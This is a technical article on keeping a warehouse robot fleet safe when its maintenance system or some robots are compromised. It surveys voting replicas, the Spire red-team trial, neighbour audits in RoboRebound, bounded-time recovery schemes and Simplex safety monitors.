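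A robot can act without tracking the vote itself, once it holds matching commands signed by *f* + 1 different replicas. With *f* = 1, it needs two signatures. At most one of the signers is compromised, so at least one is honest, and an honest replica signs a command only after a quorum has agreed to it. If replicas signed their own proposals without voting, A and B could honestly sign one order while C and D signed a conflicting one, and both orders would have the two signatures a robot requires.

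| Replicas | Liars tolerated | Quorum among replicas | Matching signatures a robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The signatures must also cover the robot's identity, the epoch number and the command's place in the sequence, or an intruder could replay a genuine command later or send it to a different robot. A change of epoch also needs *f* + 1 signatures. Otherwise one compromised replica could announce epoch 1,000,000, and every robot that accepted it would reject the real controller from then on.

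The method assumes that honest replicas reach the same answer from the same inputs, which Cai and Phan describe as a standard assumption in work on Byzantine faults. A learned route planner may break this assumption, for example by producing slightly different routes on different processors, so that the honest replicas' signatures no longer match. The operator could instead have one replica propose a route and the others check it against fixed rules, such as not entering an aisle that another robot has reserved. A compromised replica could still propose wasteful routes that follow the rules.

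An intruder can also exploit timing. In the journal version of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov point out that delaying honest machines until they exceed a system's time limits is usually easier than taking control of them. Their algorithm prevents conflicting decisions without relying on timing, although slow messages can delay it. A lease does depend on timing, and an intruder who can alter clocks through the maintenance system could make A's lease appear to last for hours. Robots that also require signatures and current epoch numbers have some protection when the clocks are wrong.

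Replicas are expensive. Cai and Phan note that *f* + 1 copies of a task are enough to detect a fault, because at least one copy is correct and its output will differ from a false one. But the system must tolerate a short period of wrong behaviour while it identifies and removes the faulty computer. That may be acceptable for a slow robot with empty floor around it but dangerous for a fast one beside a worker.

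### Spire, a replicated control system tested by attackers

Engineers have built and attacked a system of this kind for power grids. Spire, developed mainly at Johns Hopkins University, replaces the central server that a utility uses to monitor and operate its equipment with a group of replicas that vote. Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, report two trials. (SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is the industry's name for such monitoring and control software.)

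In the spring of 2017, a team of professional hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial control system at another US laboratory. Engineers had set up the commercial system according to recommendations from NIST, the US standards agency. The hackers started from the simulated company's office network and reached the commercial system's operations network within a few hours. They copied the memory of an industrial controller that operated circuit breakers, uploaded altered settings and took control of the device.

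Spire ran four replicas, enough to tolerate one that sent false messages. From the same starting point, the attackers still could not see any of Spire after a couple of hours, and asked for a direct connection to its operations network. They spent two days there trying to impersonate machines, intercept messages and flood the network, without success. Spire's developers were allowed to watch but not to intervene.

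On the third day, the organisers gave the attackers one of the four replicas. The attackers switched off its communications, which had no effect because the other three could carry on. They then ran altered communication software, which the other replicas rejected, and tried to exploit known operating-system flaws, which the developers had already patched. Finally, the organisers gave them full control of the machine and Spire's source code, but they still failed to disrupt the system.

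The result is good evidence that a replicated controller can keep working with an intruder inside one replica. It is weaker evidence for the voting, because the attackers concentrated on the communication software and ordinary network protection stopped most of their earlier attempts. Babay and colleagues believe that without this protection the attackers could probably have interrupted service before reaching the replicated software. They also accept that the attackers might have succeeded with more time.

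Most of the report's authors had worked on the system they were testing. The comparison may also overstate Spire's advantage. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence programme behind the project, describes the commercial setup as compliant with NIST guidance "but otherwise undefended", so the test does not show how Spire compares with a conventional system that specialists have hardened with equal care.

In early 2018, the team ran Spire for six days at a power plant in Hawaii that was not generating electricity. During the trial, which included no attacks, six replicas controlled three real circuit breakers without disturbing other systems, and the operators' screens showed changes faster than those of the plant's commercial system.

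The *Spire* project at Johns Hopkins later built a version for substations, where equipment must react within about 4 milliseconds. The project reports that this version withstood another attack by Sandia in a 2022 exercise that included protective relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy. The project's latest listed release is from March 2025.

Spire's version for control centres works to a time limit of roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 to 40 centimetres in that time. The limit is probably short enough for assigning tasks and releasing routes, but too long for steering around a person.

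Gandhi and colleagues explain why replicating each robot's onboard controller is a poor alternative. An intruder with access to a robot could compromise every copy stored on it. Copies on other robots would depend on radio links that change as the robots move, and a robot that briefly lost contact with its copies could crash. Voting therefore suits the fleet controller better, and individual robots need other safeguards, such as having neighbouring robots audit their behaviour.

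If too many of Spire's replicas crash and lose their records, the system can also restart by reading the current state from its field equipment. A fleet controller can't rely on this method when its robots are suspect, because compromised robots may report false positions. Staff would need independent evidence of where the robots are, such as from ceiling cameras or a walk around the floor.

### One maintenance server behind all the replicas

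Quorum sizes are calculated for an assumed number of compromised replicas, *f*. The calculation holds only if an intruder who takes over one replica does not gain the others by the same means. In the invented warehouse, the one maintenance server can alter all five replicas. Tolerating five compromised replicas would take 16 in total, but adding them would not help because the same server would update those too. In Spire's 2017 test, the attackers were given one replica, not a server that could update all four.

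Separate administration addresses this weakness if the replicas are divided among enough servers. Suppose one server maintains A, B and C, and another maintains D and E. An intruder who takes over the second server controls two replicas, and robots that accept two matching signatures will obey whatever those two sign. For the fleet to keep working safely after losing one maintenance server, no server can maintain more than *f* replicas. Three servers can therefore maintain at most 3*f* replicas, but the group needs at least 3*f* + 1. The operator needs at least four separately run maintenance servers, however many replicas there are.

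An operator who only wants to prevent false commands can use two replicas, each maintained by a separate server, and have the robots require both signatures. An intruder in one server can then stop the fleet by withholding a signature, but cannot command it. Few warehouses are likely to employ four independent maintenance teams, and teams that log in through the same staff directory would not be fully independent.

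Running different software on each replica makes it harder to use one flaw against all of them. Spire compiles each replica's program with a randomly rearranged layout, without changing its behaviour. Babay and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that one exploit would work against two such versions. The rearrangement does not remove errors in the program's logic, and the replicas still need a well-protected operating system.

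The operator could go further and have separate teams write each replica from the same specification. According to a 2020 blog review of Castro and Liskov's paper *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, this is difficult and does not always work, because developers tend to make similar mistakes. Separately written replicas may also share a fault if they all use the same learned model to choose routes. An intruder with administrator access does not need a software flaw, because the maintenance server can install a malicious program on each replica, whatever software it was running.

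Staggered updates limit how many replicas can change at once. If staff update one replica, compare its decisions with the others for a week and then update the next, a malicious update that acts immediately will affect only the first replica, but one that stays dormant for five weeks will reach them all. The schedule also delays genuine security fixes, and it provides no protection if the compromised maintenance server can bypass it. Each replica would have to enforce the delay itself, in a part of its software that the server cannot alter.

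Spire's full design instead takes replicas down in turn and restores each to a known clean state with a newly rearranged program. To tolerate *f* compromised replicas while *k* others are being restored, the group needs 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 replicas, or six when *f* and *k* are both one. The 2018 trial used six replicas, whereas the four in the 2017 attack did not support automatic restoration. Regular restoration limits the time an intruder has to take over several replicas, provided the intruder cannot reach the source of the clean copies.

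Besides checking signatures and epoch numbers, a robot can refuse to exceed a speed limit or enter a closed area, whoever gives the order. These limits still protect people if every replica is compromised. An intruder in the maintenance system could disable them, however, unless they run on hardware that the system cannot reprogram or the robot accepts only software signed with keys kept elsewhere. Fixed rules also cannot catch every harmful order, such as a command to carry the wrong pallet down an open aisle at a permitted speed.

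For an operator with one maintenance server, five voting replicas therefore protect mainly against breakdowns. They protect against an intruder in the maintenance system only after the operator replaces the shared means of changing them with separate ones.

### Two groups in one building

If the operator cannot establish one trustworthy controller for all the robots, two groups can work under separate controllers as long as neither group ever needs the other's agreement. The simplest way is to give each group its own floor area, with a boundary that neither controller can move. The groups then avoid traffic conflicts with each other even if all communication between them fails.

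Suppose staff in the invented warehouse have verified 20 robots and put them under a rebuilt controller, while the other 40 remain suspect and work slowly under restrictions. The staff need to leave empty floor along the boundary in case a robot stops late. The distance a robot needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 3 metres. If robots can approach from both sides, the strip must be at least 6 metres wide, plus an allowance for errors in their positions and for loads that project beyond the robot. At 8 metres per second, with the same brakes, one robot would need 36 metres. Slowing the robots down is usually the cheapest way to save floor space. A loaded robot on a dusty floor may brake less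 well, so the operator should measure stopping distances under the worst expected conditions.

This calculation assumes that the robot tries to stop, but an intruder who controls the robot can drive it straight across an empty strip. Gandhi and colleagues suggest keeping some distance between robots as an extra precaution in a system that soon disables a compromised one. Distance alone only delays a collision. If staff do not trust the suspect robots' brakes, they must either cut the robots' power or have a physical barrier strong enough to stop them.

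Both groups may need the same lifts. If there are two, the operator can reserve one for each group and have each lift's own controls reject orders from the other group. A single lift could alternate between groups on a timetable, but a robot that broke down inside would block the next group's turn, and the timetable would need gaps between turns to allow for clock errors. A worker could instead switch the lift between groups with a key, which is slower but lets the worker see whether the lift is empty. None of these arrangements is safe if the lift's controls accept commands from the compromised maintenance system.

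Chargers impose a similar limit. A group without its own chargers can work only until its batteries run down, and a robot with a flat battery may block an aisle. Each group should also have a second route to its chargers, in case a compromised robot blocks the first.

If goods have to cross the boundary, a robot can leave a pallet in a handover bay with a gate on each side. A worker can open the far gate only after the robot has left and the near gate has closed. Each transfer takes longer, and stock in the suspect group's area may be hard to reach. The fleet loses some efficiency because neither controller can use the whole floor.

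### Coordination among many malicious robots

Some researchers try to let the robots agree among themselves without a trusted controller. In the usual method, called consensus, each robot repeatedly averages its own value, such as a proposed speed, with those of its neighbours. A malicious robot can pull the average towards any value. Many defences discard extreme values, but they need a densely connected network and a known upper limit on the number of malicious robots.

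In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) prove that honest robots can reach agreement among any number of malicious ones if they have separate evidence of who is honest. Each message comes with a trust score between 0 and 1, which a robot might derive from physical characteristics of the radio signal. A score above one half suggests an honest sender. The receiving robot subtracts one half from each score, adds up the results for each neighbour, and ignores any neighbour whose total is negative.

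Early totals are unreliable, so each robot at first stays close to its own starting value:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *λ*(*t*) *x*(0) + (1 − *λ*(*t*)) × (average of its own value and those of trusted neighbours)

Here *x* is the robot's value and *λ* measures its uncertainty about which robots to trust. As evidence accumulates, *λ* falls towards zero and the robot relies more on its neighbours. When *λ* falls more slowly, the robots take longer to agree but end closer to the value they would have reached without any malicious robots.

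The chance of misjudging a neighbour falls exponentially with the number of messages, at a rate that depends on how informative the scores are. In the team's simulation, malicious senders had an average score of about 0.43, only slightly below one half. With that average, the paper's formula gives an upper limit on the chance of still trusting a particular malicious neighbour of 36% after 100 messages and 0.6% after 500, though the true chance may be lower. A robot that exchanges ten messages a second would take 50 seconds to collect 500, which is a long time for two robots approaching the same junction.

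In the simulation, two columns of five vehicles merged and had to agree on a common speed with three malicious vehicles present. An earlier method ignored all neighbours for a fixed period and then trusted its classification of them. When that period was slightly too short, the new method came much closer to the correct speed. Ballotta and colleagues drew the trust scores from probability distributions they chose, so the simulation does not test whether real radios in a building full of metal shelves would produce scores this good.

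The proof allows any number of malicious robots, but it requires that the trust scores be right on average, that the honest robots stay connected without relying on malicious ones to pass messages, that the network not change, and that all values stay within known limits. A fixed network is hard to maintain in a warehouse because robots gain and lose radio contact as they move.

The trust scores are the greatest difficulty after an intruder breaks into the maintenance system. Signal characteristics can help expose a robot that pretends to be several others or reports a false position. But a robot with altered software can send a harmful proposal using its own radio, identity and true position, and its signal may look just like a healthy robot's. The intruder may also have altered the software that calculates the scores on every robot.

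Even with reliable scores, averaging suits only some decisions. Robots can settle on a speed between two proposals, and small remaining differences do little harm. But only one robot at a time may enter aisle 4, so the warehouse still needs a quorum, a fixed division of the floor or a person to decide which one.

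## Prototypes that shut off a misbehaving robot in a fixed time

Quorums, leases and epoch numbers help a robot recognise the right controller, but a robot with altered software can ignore every order. Something else has to detect its misbehaviour and cut off its motors and radio. A group at the University of Pennsylvania has worked since at least 2015 on systems that do this within a fixed time. Its prototype for groups of robots, RoboRebound, uses two cheap chips in each robot and regular checks by the robot's neighbours.

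### Allowing a fault to act briefly

A group of 3*f* + 1 voting replicas hides a fault completely, so no wrong command gets out. Bounded-time recovery has a weaker aim: the system may behave wrongly for a short time after a fault, but it must exclude the faulty part or reach a safe state by a stated deadline. Chen, Xiao and colleagues proposed this in *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (2015) for machines such as aircraft and factory equipment. These machines have enough inertia to tolerate a brief run of wrong commands, which will not, for example, push an aeroplane out of its safe range of flight.

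Under their definition, a system has a recovery bound of *R* seconds if its outputs are correct throughout any interval with no new faults during it or in the *R* seconds before it. A bound of zero would mean hiding every fault, as voting replicas do. With no bound, the system would only have to recover eventually.

An intruder who controls several computers can use them one after another. If each recovery takes up to *R* seconds, *k* compromised computers can cause up to *kR* seconds of wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues recommend setting *R* = *D*/*f*, where *D* is the number of seconds before damage occurs and *f* is the number of computers the intruder may control. With three compromised computers and six seconds before a collision, each recovery may take no more than two seconds.

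The group's REBOUND system (2021) applies the idea to computers joined by a fast, reliable network, such as the one inside a car. As Cai and Phan describe it, *f* + 1 computers run each task. A computer that finds a mismatch sends evidence to the others, which repeat the calculation to find the wrong result. They then switch to a schedule that leaves out the faulty computer. Engineers calculate these schedules beforehand for every combination of failures and store them on each computer. The project's web page, *BTR for CPS*, describes a simulated attack on a network modelled on a Volvo XC90's, in which the cruise control misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds with REBOUND.

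REBOUND fails if the network delays or loses the evidence. GeoShield (2025) extends the method to distant sites with unreliable connections. It guarantees that if a fault occurs at time *t*, the system will be safe by *t* + *D*, provided no other fault occurs before then. With up to *F* faulty computers in total, recovery takes at most *F* × *D*.

In GeoShield, each site regularly sends the others a message called a heartbeat, which carries signatures from *f* + 1 computers endorsing the site's recent commands. The receiving site treats a command without enough signatures as faulty and asks for a correct one. If no heartbeat arrives, or no correct command comes in time, it switches to a safe mode.

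Cai and Phan tested GeoShield on a simulated train travelling at 90 metres per second towards an obstacle 10 kilometres away. A compromised computer in the control centre authorised the train to travel 20 kilometres. Without GeoShield, the driver saw the obstacle 3 kilometres ahead and braked too late. With GeoShield, the train received the false authorisation at 35.10 seconds, found no valid endorsement in the heartbeat due at 36 seconds, and received a corrected authorisation at 36.08 seconds. It braked hard briefly, then stopped normally. The guaranteed limit is looser than this result, because with one heartbeat a second and a timeout of 0.2 seconds, the paper's formula allows at least 2.4 seconds between detecting a fault and starting recovery at every affected site.

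The researchers also tested GeoShield's limits on late and missing messages by simulating 30 days of operation 10,000 times, with up to one compromised computer at each of two sites. With well-chosen settings, the system stayed in normal operation for all 30 days in 99.9% of runs, compared with about 11% without these limits. With overly strict settings, it performed badly because it flagged healthy computers and sometimes passed their tasks to compromised ones. PISTIS, an earlier protocol, used between 16 and 152 times as much processor time per task as GeoShield. The team measured processor times on real machines and network delays between servers in eight US states, but simulated the trains.

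### RoboRebound's two chips

When REBOUND or GeoShield excludes a computer, the other computers stop using its results. This would not stop a compromised robot, because the robot controls its own motors. Other robots also can't tell what its sensors detected, so it could explain a swerve by reporting an obstacle that was never there.

Gandhi and colleagues address both problems by adding two small chips to each robot. The sensor chip passes sensor readings to the onboard controller. The actuator chip sits between the controller and the robot's motors and radio, so every movement command and message goes through it. The chips run fixed programs that an intruder in the controller cannot rewrite, and the controller has no wire for restarting them. As a result, a misbehaving robot can affect its surroundings only until its actuator chip cuts it off, a guarantee the team calls bounded-time interaction.

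Each chip keeps a running fingerprint of the data it has passed on. When it handles item *d*ᵢ, it calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ)

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins the two pieces of data. Each fingerprint includes the one before it, so anyone who changes or omits an item also changes every later fingerprint. The chips store only the latest value, while the controller keeps the full log of readings, messages and commands.

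Suppose robot 12 in the invented warehouse uses this system. Every few seconds it requests an audit from several neighbouring robots. It sends each one the recent part of its log, a checkpoint of the controller's internal state at the start of that part, and the fingerprints from both chips. The fingerprints carry a code that can't be produced without the fleet's secret key. Each neighbour recalculates the fingerprints from the log, which reveals any reading or command that robot 12 left out or altered. It then loads the checkpoint into its own copy of the control program, feeds in the recorded inputs, and compares the resulting commands and messages with those in the log.

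If everything matches, the neighbour's actuator chip issues a token, a short coded message that identifies both robots, the checkpoint and the time on robot 12's own clock, so the robots do not need synchronised clocks. If anything fails to match, the neighbour ignores the request, without having to report robot 12 or get the rest of the fleet to agree.

Robot 12's actuator chip regularly checks that it has recent tokens from at least *f* + 1 different robots, where *f* is the largest number of compromised robots the operator has planned for. If it doesn't, the chip erases its working key and puts the robot into its safe state. Without the key, the chip does not pass on motor commands or radio messages from the controller.

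Because an audit checks only behaviour, a compromised robot keeps receiving tokens as long as it behaves exactly like a healthy one. It can wait for a moment when a few seconds of misbehaviour will do the most harm. Detecting the compromise earlier would require checking the software itself, such as by remote attestation.

### Why colluding robots run out of tokens

A compromised controller can ask its chip to issue a token without an audit, so compromised robots can approve each other. Suppose *f* is 3 and an intruder controls robots 12, 31 and 40. Robot 12 can get one token each from robots 31 and 40, but its own chip will not issue a token to itself, and extra tokens from the same neighbour do not count. It therefore has two of the four tokens it needs. The other two would have to come from uncompromised robots, which will not issue any once robot 12's log shows a wrong command. Gandhi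 and colleagues cautiously allow for *f* tokens from compromised robots, here three, which would still leave robot 12 one short.

Each token names its recipient and expires, so Robot 12 cannot use another robot's tokens or save old ones. It also cannot skip the part of the log that contains the wrong command, because each audit must start either from when the robot was switched on or from a checkpoint that *f* + 1 robots have already approved.

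Honest robots must also be able to collect enough tokens when the compromised ones refuse to issue any. In a group of *n* robots within radio range of each other, of which *f* are compromised, each honest robot has *n* − *f* − 1 honest neighbours. It needs *f* + 1 tokens, so *n* − *f* − 1 ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 2. Tolerating three compromised robots therefore requires a group of at least eight.

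Compromised robots might surround an honest one to keep it from reaching auditors. Gandhi and colleagues think this would rarely work because radio signals normally reach past the nearest robots. They cite an outdoor trial with near-perfect transmission within 20 metres. Metal shelves could make reception worse. Jamming the radio channel would stop the robots here too, once their tokens ran out. A compromised robot could try to overload its neighbours with audit requests, so the actuator chip limits how many it can send.

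### Tests on real chips and in simulation

The team put both chips on SecBot, its small wheeled robot, using microcontrollers that cost about €3 each. The sensor chip needed 106 lines of code and the actuator chip 145. The team considers the code short enough to inspect carefully by hand, and perhaps to verify with a mathematical proof.

The researchers then timed the chips' operations and calculated the load under demanding conditions, with ten neighbours in contact, audits every four seconds and *f* set to 3. In the worst case, the protocol would use 5.99% of the sensor chip's processing time and 17.28% of the actuator chip's. This is good evidence that cheap chips can run the protocol, but the percentages are calculated from measured times and an assumed workload, not measured on physical robots auditing each other.

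The tests with groups of robots took place in ns-3, a network simulator. Flocks of 16 to 324 robots moved towards a destination while auditing each other. No robots crashed and no healthy robot shut down. Storage and radio traffic per robot rose with flock size at first, then levelled off because each robot received messages only from those within range. In the largest flocks, however, the robots were 64 metres apart. Robots in a warehouse usually work much closer together, so each would receive messages from more neighbours and have a longer log to send.

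Suppose all 60 robots in the invented warehouse can receive each other's messages and send the same kinds of message as the simulated flock. Each log would grow by about 1.6 kilobytes per second. If each robot sent its log to four auditors, the fleet would produce about 3 megabits of traffic per second, which an ordinary wireless network can carry. Camera images or laser scans would add far more data. Gandhi and colleagues warn that their small chips would have difficulty handling data from laser scanners, and that more powerful trusted chips might need formal verification because they would be more complex.

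The team also simulated an attack on 25 robots in a 100-by-100-metre area. After 15 seconds, one compromised robot began to send false position reports like those in the 125-robot simulation. Without RoboRebound, the healthy robots were still keeping away from the destination after 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot immediately failed its audits, its tokens expired and its chip disabled it. The other robots were briefly disturbed but finished in roughly the same positions as in a run without an attack.

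Gandhi and colleagues present this experiment as an illustration, not as proof that the system is secure. They describe the attack as unsophisticated, so a more skilful intruder might do more harm before the deadline. The simulated area contained no obstacles, and the robots again followed a flocking rule. The experiment supports the claim that neighbours can limit the spread of false messages, but it does not test whether a shutdown would come soon enough to prevent a collision in an aisle.

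### How far a robot can travel before shutdown

The distance a compromised robot can travel before its chip reacts depends on how long a token remains valid. Gandhi and colleagues do not state this period, but they require it to be longer than the time between audits, which was four seconds in their tests. An intruder who starts misbehaving just after a successful audit can continue for almost the whole period. At 8 metres per second, the speed the paper gives for Ocado's robots, the robot could therefore travel more than 32 metres.

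The table adds the distance the robot then needs to brake to a stop, assuming a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the figure used earlier for the boundary strip. A robot that coasts after losing power may need more distance.

| Speed | Distance in 4 seconds | Braking distance | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 32 m | 32 m | More than 64 m |
| 2 m/s | 8 m | 2 m | More than 10 m |
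| 1 m/s | 4 m | 0.5 m | More than 4.5 m |

Sixty robots on a square grid, 64 metres apart, would cover almost 25 hectares. At 10 metres apart, they would need about 6,000 square metres, which is possible on a large floor but would prevent them from working side by side. The operator also has to calculate the spacing from the highest speed the motors can reach, because an intruder who controls the onboard software can remove a speed limit set there. A robot that normally moves at 2 metres per second may therefore need the spacing for 8 metres per second.

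More frequent audits would shorten the distance a robot travels before shutdown. If robots audited each other every second, the actuator chip's load would rise to at most about 69%, four times the published worst case. Total radio traffic might change little, because Gandhi and colleagues found in simulation that it did not vary much with the audit period. Even with audits every second, a robot moving at 8 metres per second would travel more than 8 metres before shutdown and another 32 while braking. For fast robots, better brakes or a lower top speed would help more than more frequent audits.

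A few seconds can be enough to start lasting damage. *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gandhi, 2024) cites the later of the two Ocado fires as an example of a fault with immediate physical consequences. Shutting the robots off seconds after they collided would not have undone the crash. The method is better suited to faults whose harm builds up gradually, such as false position reports or a slow robot leaving its route with plenty of free floor around it.

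### When the intruder controls the maintenance system

RoboRebound's codes depend on a master key that every chip in the fleet shares. At the start of each mission, the operator uses this key to give the chips a temporary mission key, which they use to produce and check tokens. Gandhi and colleagues advise the owner to guard the master key as carefully as a private signing key. But an operator might store it on the maintenance server. An intruder there could then work out the mission key and forge tokens in any robot's name, so a compromised robot would never run out of them.

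Replacing a stolen master key would be laborious because each chip accepts a master key only once. In the hypothetical warehouse, technicians would have to remove 120 chips from 60 circuit boards and install new ones. The new chips would cost less than €400 in total at the team's prices.

The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the master key on an offline computer and preparing the mission-key messages there. The design disguises the mission key inside these messages, so the maintenance server could deliver them without having access to the key. Each message also has a sequence number, which prevents an intruder from reloading an old key. The intruder could still withhold the messages, which would prevent the robots from starting.

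Even with the key protected, enough compromised robots could keep each other running. In the invented warehouse, the log shows an update sent to eight robots. If *f* is 3, each of the eight needs four tokens and could get them from the other seven, without approval from any healthy robot. Setting *f* to 8 would prevent this, because each would need nine tokens. With 60 robots, *f* can be no higher than 29, and every increase adds more audits. No setting would help if the intruder altered all 60 robots.

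The replay also relies on software that the maintenance system installs. Each neighbour compares robot 12's commands with those from its own copy of the control program. If the server has given every robot the same malicious program, the replays will match and the robots will approve each other's harmful behaviour, even though every chip is working correctly.

A genuine update can cause the opposite problem. If staff install a new version on eight robots first, neighbours with the old version may calculate different commands and refuse to issue tokens to those eight. With *f* at 3, the eight can audit one another and keep working, but eight compromised robots could do the same. The chips cannot distinguish an approved new version from a malicious one, so the operator needs another way to establish which program the auditors should use.

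Even if an intruder took over all the onboard controllers, the chips' fingerprints would remain reliable evidence of what each sensor reported and what commands reached each motor, provided that the intruder had neither the master key nor a way to rewrite the chips. Staff could copy the matching logs to clean computers and replay them with a verified control program. They would need to start early, because robots delete old parts of the log after successful audits.

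Designers could go further and make the actuator chip require a token from a computer in the clean zone. Compromised robots could then no longer keep each other running, no matter how many there were. RoboRebound does not include such a rule, and if the clean-zone computer failed, the fleet could stop. Designers would also have to add the chips before an attack, which Gandhi and colleagues note is much easier in a new robot than in an existing one.

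### Replaying a learned controller

RoboRebound's audits work only with deterministic controllers, which always produce the same commands from the same starting state and inputs. If a healthy robot's logged commands differ even slightly from its neighbours' replays, it gets no tokens and shuts down. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that deterministic control programs are widely used. However, many learned controllers are not deterministic.

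Some learned models choose between possible actions at random. Others vary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, but they may divide a long sum differently from one run to the next, and robots may have different processors. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change a model's choice if the model rates passing a pallet on the left and on the right almost equally.

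Recording the seed can make random choices repeatable. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random values, so a neighbour that uses the same seed will get the same values. The controller must not choose its own seed, because an intruder could try thousands until one led the model to a harmful action that would pass the audit. The sensor chip could supply the seed instead and record it like any other input.

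A fixed seed does not remove rounding differences. The robots would also need software that does the arithmetic in the same order every time, and perhaps identical processors. Their models and settings would have to match exactly, and the checkpoint would have to include any memory that affects the model's decisions.

Replay also multiplies the computing work. With *f* at 3, at least four neighbours repeat each robot's calculations, so on average each robot runs its own controller and replays at least four others. This is manageable for a simple flocking rule, but a learned model that already uses half the onboard processor would leave room for only one replay.

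If auditors accept commands that are close to their own result, an intruder could push every command to the edge of the permitted range, for example by always braking a little late. A small tolerance also does not help when two acceptable decisions are far apart, such as turning left or right.

Another option is a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles. The learned model outputs a proposed movement, and a simple deterministic program checks whether the robot could still stop in the clear space ahead. If it couldn't, a simpler controller takes over. Neighbouring robots could repeat this check using logs of the proposed movement and sensor readings, without running the learned model, so a healthy robot would not shut down just because its model was unpredictable.

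The envelope would have to be correct for the particular robot and its surroundings. Gandhi and colleagues raise a similar objection to Simplex, an older design in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one. Simplex needs a trustworthy safety controller for each application, whereas RoboRebound's chips can stay the same for every task. Like the fixed limits on orders, an envelope permits harmful actions that stay within it, such as waiting in another robot's way at a safe distance.

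### Checking robots from the outside

Robots can also check each other's movements without replaying any software. A 2024 method uses the distances between robots, and a 2023 method looks for robots that deviate from announced warehouse plans. Both predate RoboRebound (2025). If robot 31 measures that robot 12 is 4 metres away, but their reported positions are 10 metres apart, the measurement or at least one reported position must be wrong. If the plan sends robot 12 past robot 31 at a certain time and robot 31 does not detect it, robot 12 may have left its route.

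These checks can work with a nondeterministic controller because they compare the robot's movement with a measurement or a plan, without reproducing the controller's decisions. They are weaker in other ways. A robot can damage its load while keeping to its plan and reporting its true position. Several compromised robots could confirm each other's false positions if no healthy robot were close enough to contradict them. Comparing movement with announced plans also gives no protection if the intruder controls the fleet controller and announces harmful plans.

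Gandhi and colleagues describe an older method that needs neither distances nor plans. Some robots briefly depart from their normal movement to see whether the others respond as expected. In a busy aisle, these test movements would take up space and could create a hazard.

Detecting that a robot has reported a false position does not stop the robot, so the fleet still needs something like the actuator chip, which can cut off the motors without relying on the controller. A clean computer could compare reported positions with images from ceiling cameras and stop renewing a robot's permission to move if the two did not match. The cameras would need to cover the whole floor, including the spaces between tall shelves.

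## Experiments with restarting controllers on moving machines

A device such as RoboRebound's actuator chip can cut off a compromised robot's motors, but its designers must still choose a safe state for the robot. A wheeled warehouse robot can usually stand still, whereas a walking robot may fall over and a drone will drop out of the air. Researchers have therefore also tried restarting a machine's onboard computer from clean software, then using a simple controller to steady the machine. Two papers from 2017 report tests of such restarts on a laboratory helicopter, an engine and a quadcopter.

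### Why stopping can cause harm

Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that an emergency stop mid-stride can make a four-legged robot fall uncontrollably. Such a robot corrects its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second has about as much energy as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres, enough to injure someone severely. Only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources include tests on four-legged robots, so much of its reasoning comes from work on drones, cars and industrial machines.

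Losing power and losing communication have different effects on each kind of machine. The delays in the table are Sabouri's approximate thresholds.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control delay that threatens stability | About 500 ms | About 10 ms | About 100 ms |
| Loses its radio link | Can stop where it is | Must keep balancing | Can hover until its battery runs low |
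| Loses motor power | Stops, but may roll on or drop its load | Falls if it is walking | Crashes |
| Possible safe state | Load lowered, brakes on | Lying down after a controlled descent | Landed in a clear area |

Stopping is not always safe, even for a wheeled robot. *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* (Giaretta and Loutfi, 2024) describes a hypothetical robot with four independent wheels, one of which an attacker controls. If the robot stops the other three, it spins in place. Giaretta and Loutfi consider this better than driving into people or objects. In a narrow aisle, however, a spinning robot with a long load could still hit a shelf.

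A gradual stop can also come too late. *RISK* (2026) describes an attack on a model factory in which an intruder changes a robot's speed in small steps. The operator detects the attack and slows the robot gradually, as the recovery procedure requires, but can no longer prevent a collision. An abrupt stop might have made the robot drop its workpiece. The operator therefore has to step in while the robot still has room to stop as slowly as its load requires.

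### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a small verified controller takes over from the complex one when the machine gets close to a state it could not recover from. A separate program, the safety monitor, decides when to switch. Engineers developed Simplex to test new controllers on dangerous machines, and later applied it to security and to learned controllers. The small controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. It does not have to do the same job as the complex one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

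Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor keeps upright by moving the arm beneath it. A neural network did the balancing. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculated

*V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*

where *x* lists the angles and speeds of the arm and pole, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a table of numbers that the engineers derive from the machine's physics and the small controller. *V* is zero when the pole is balanced. The engineers choose *P* so that the small controller can restore balance from any state in which *V* is below 1. The monitor switched to the small controller when *V* reached 1, and returned control to the network only after *V* had fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two values prevented rapid switching back and forth. The monitor also checked that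 the network's answers were arriving on time.

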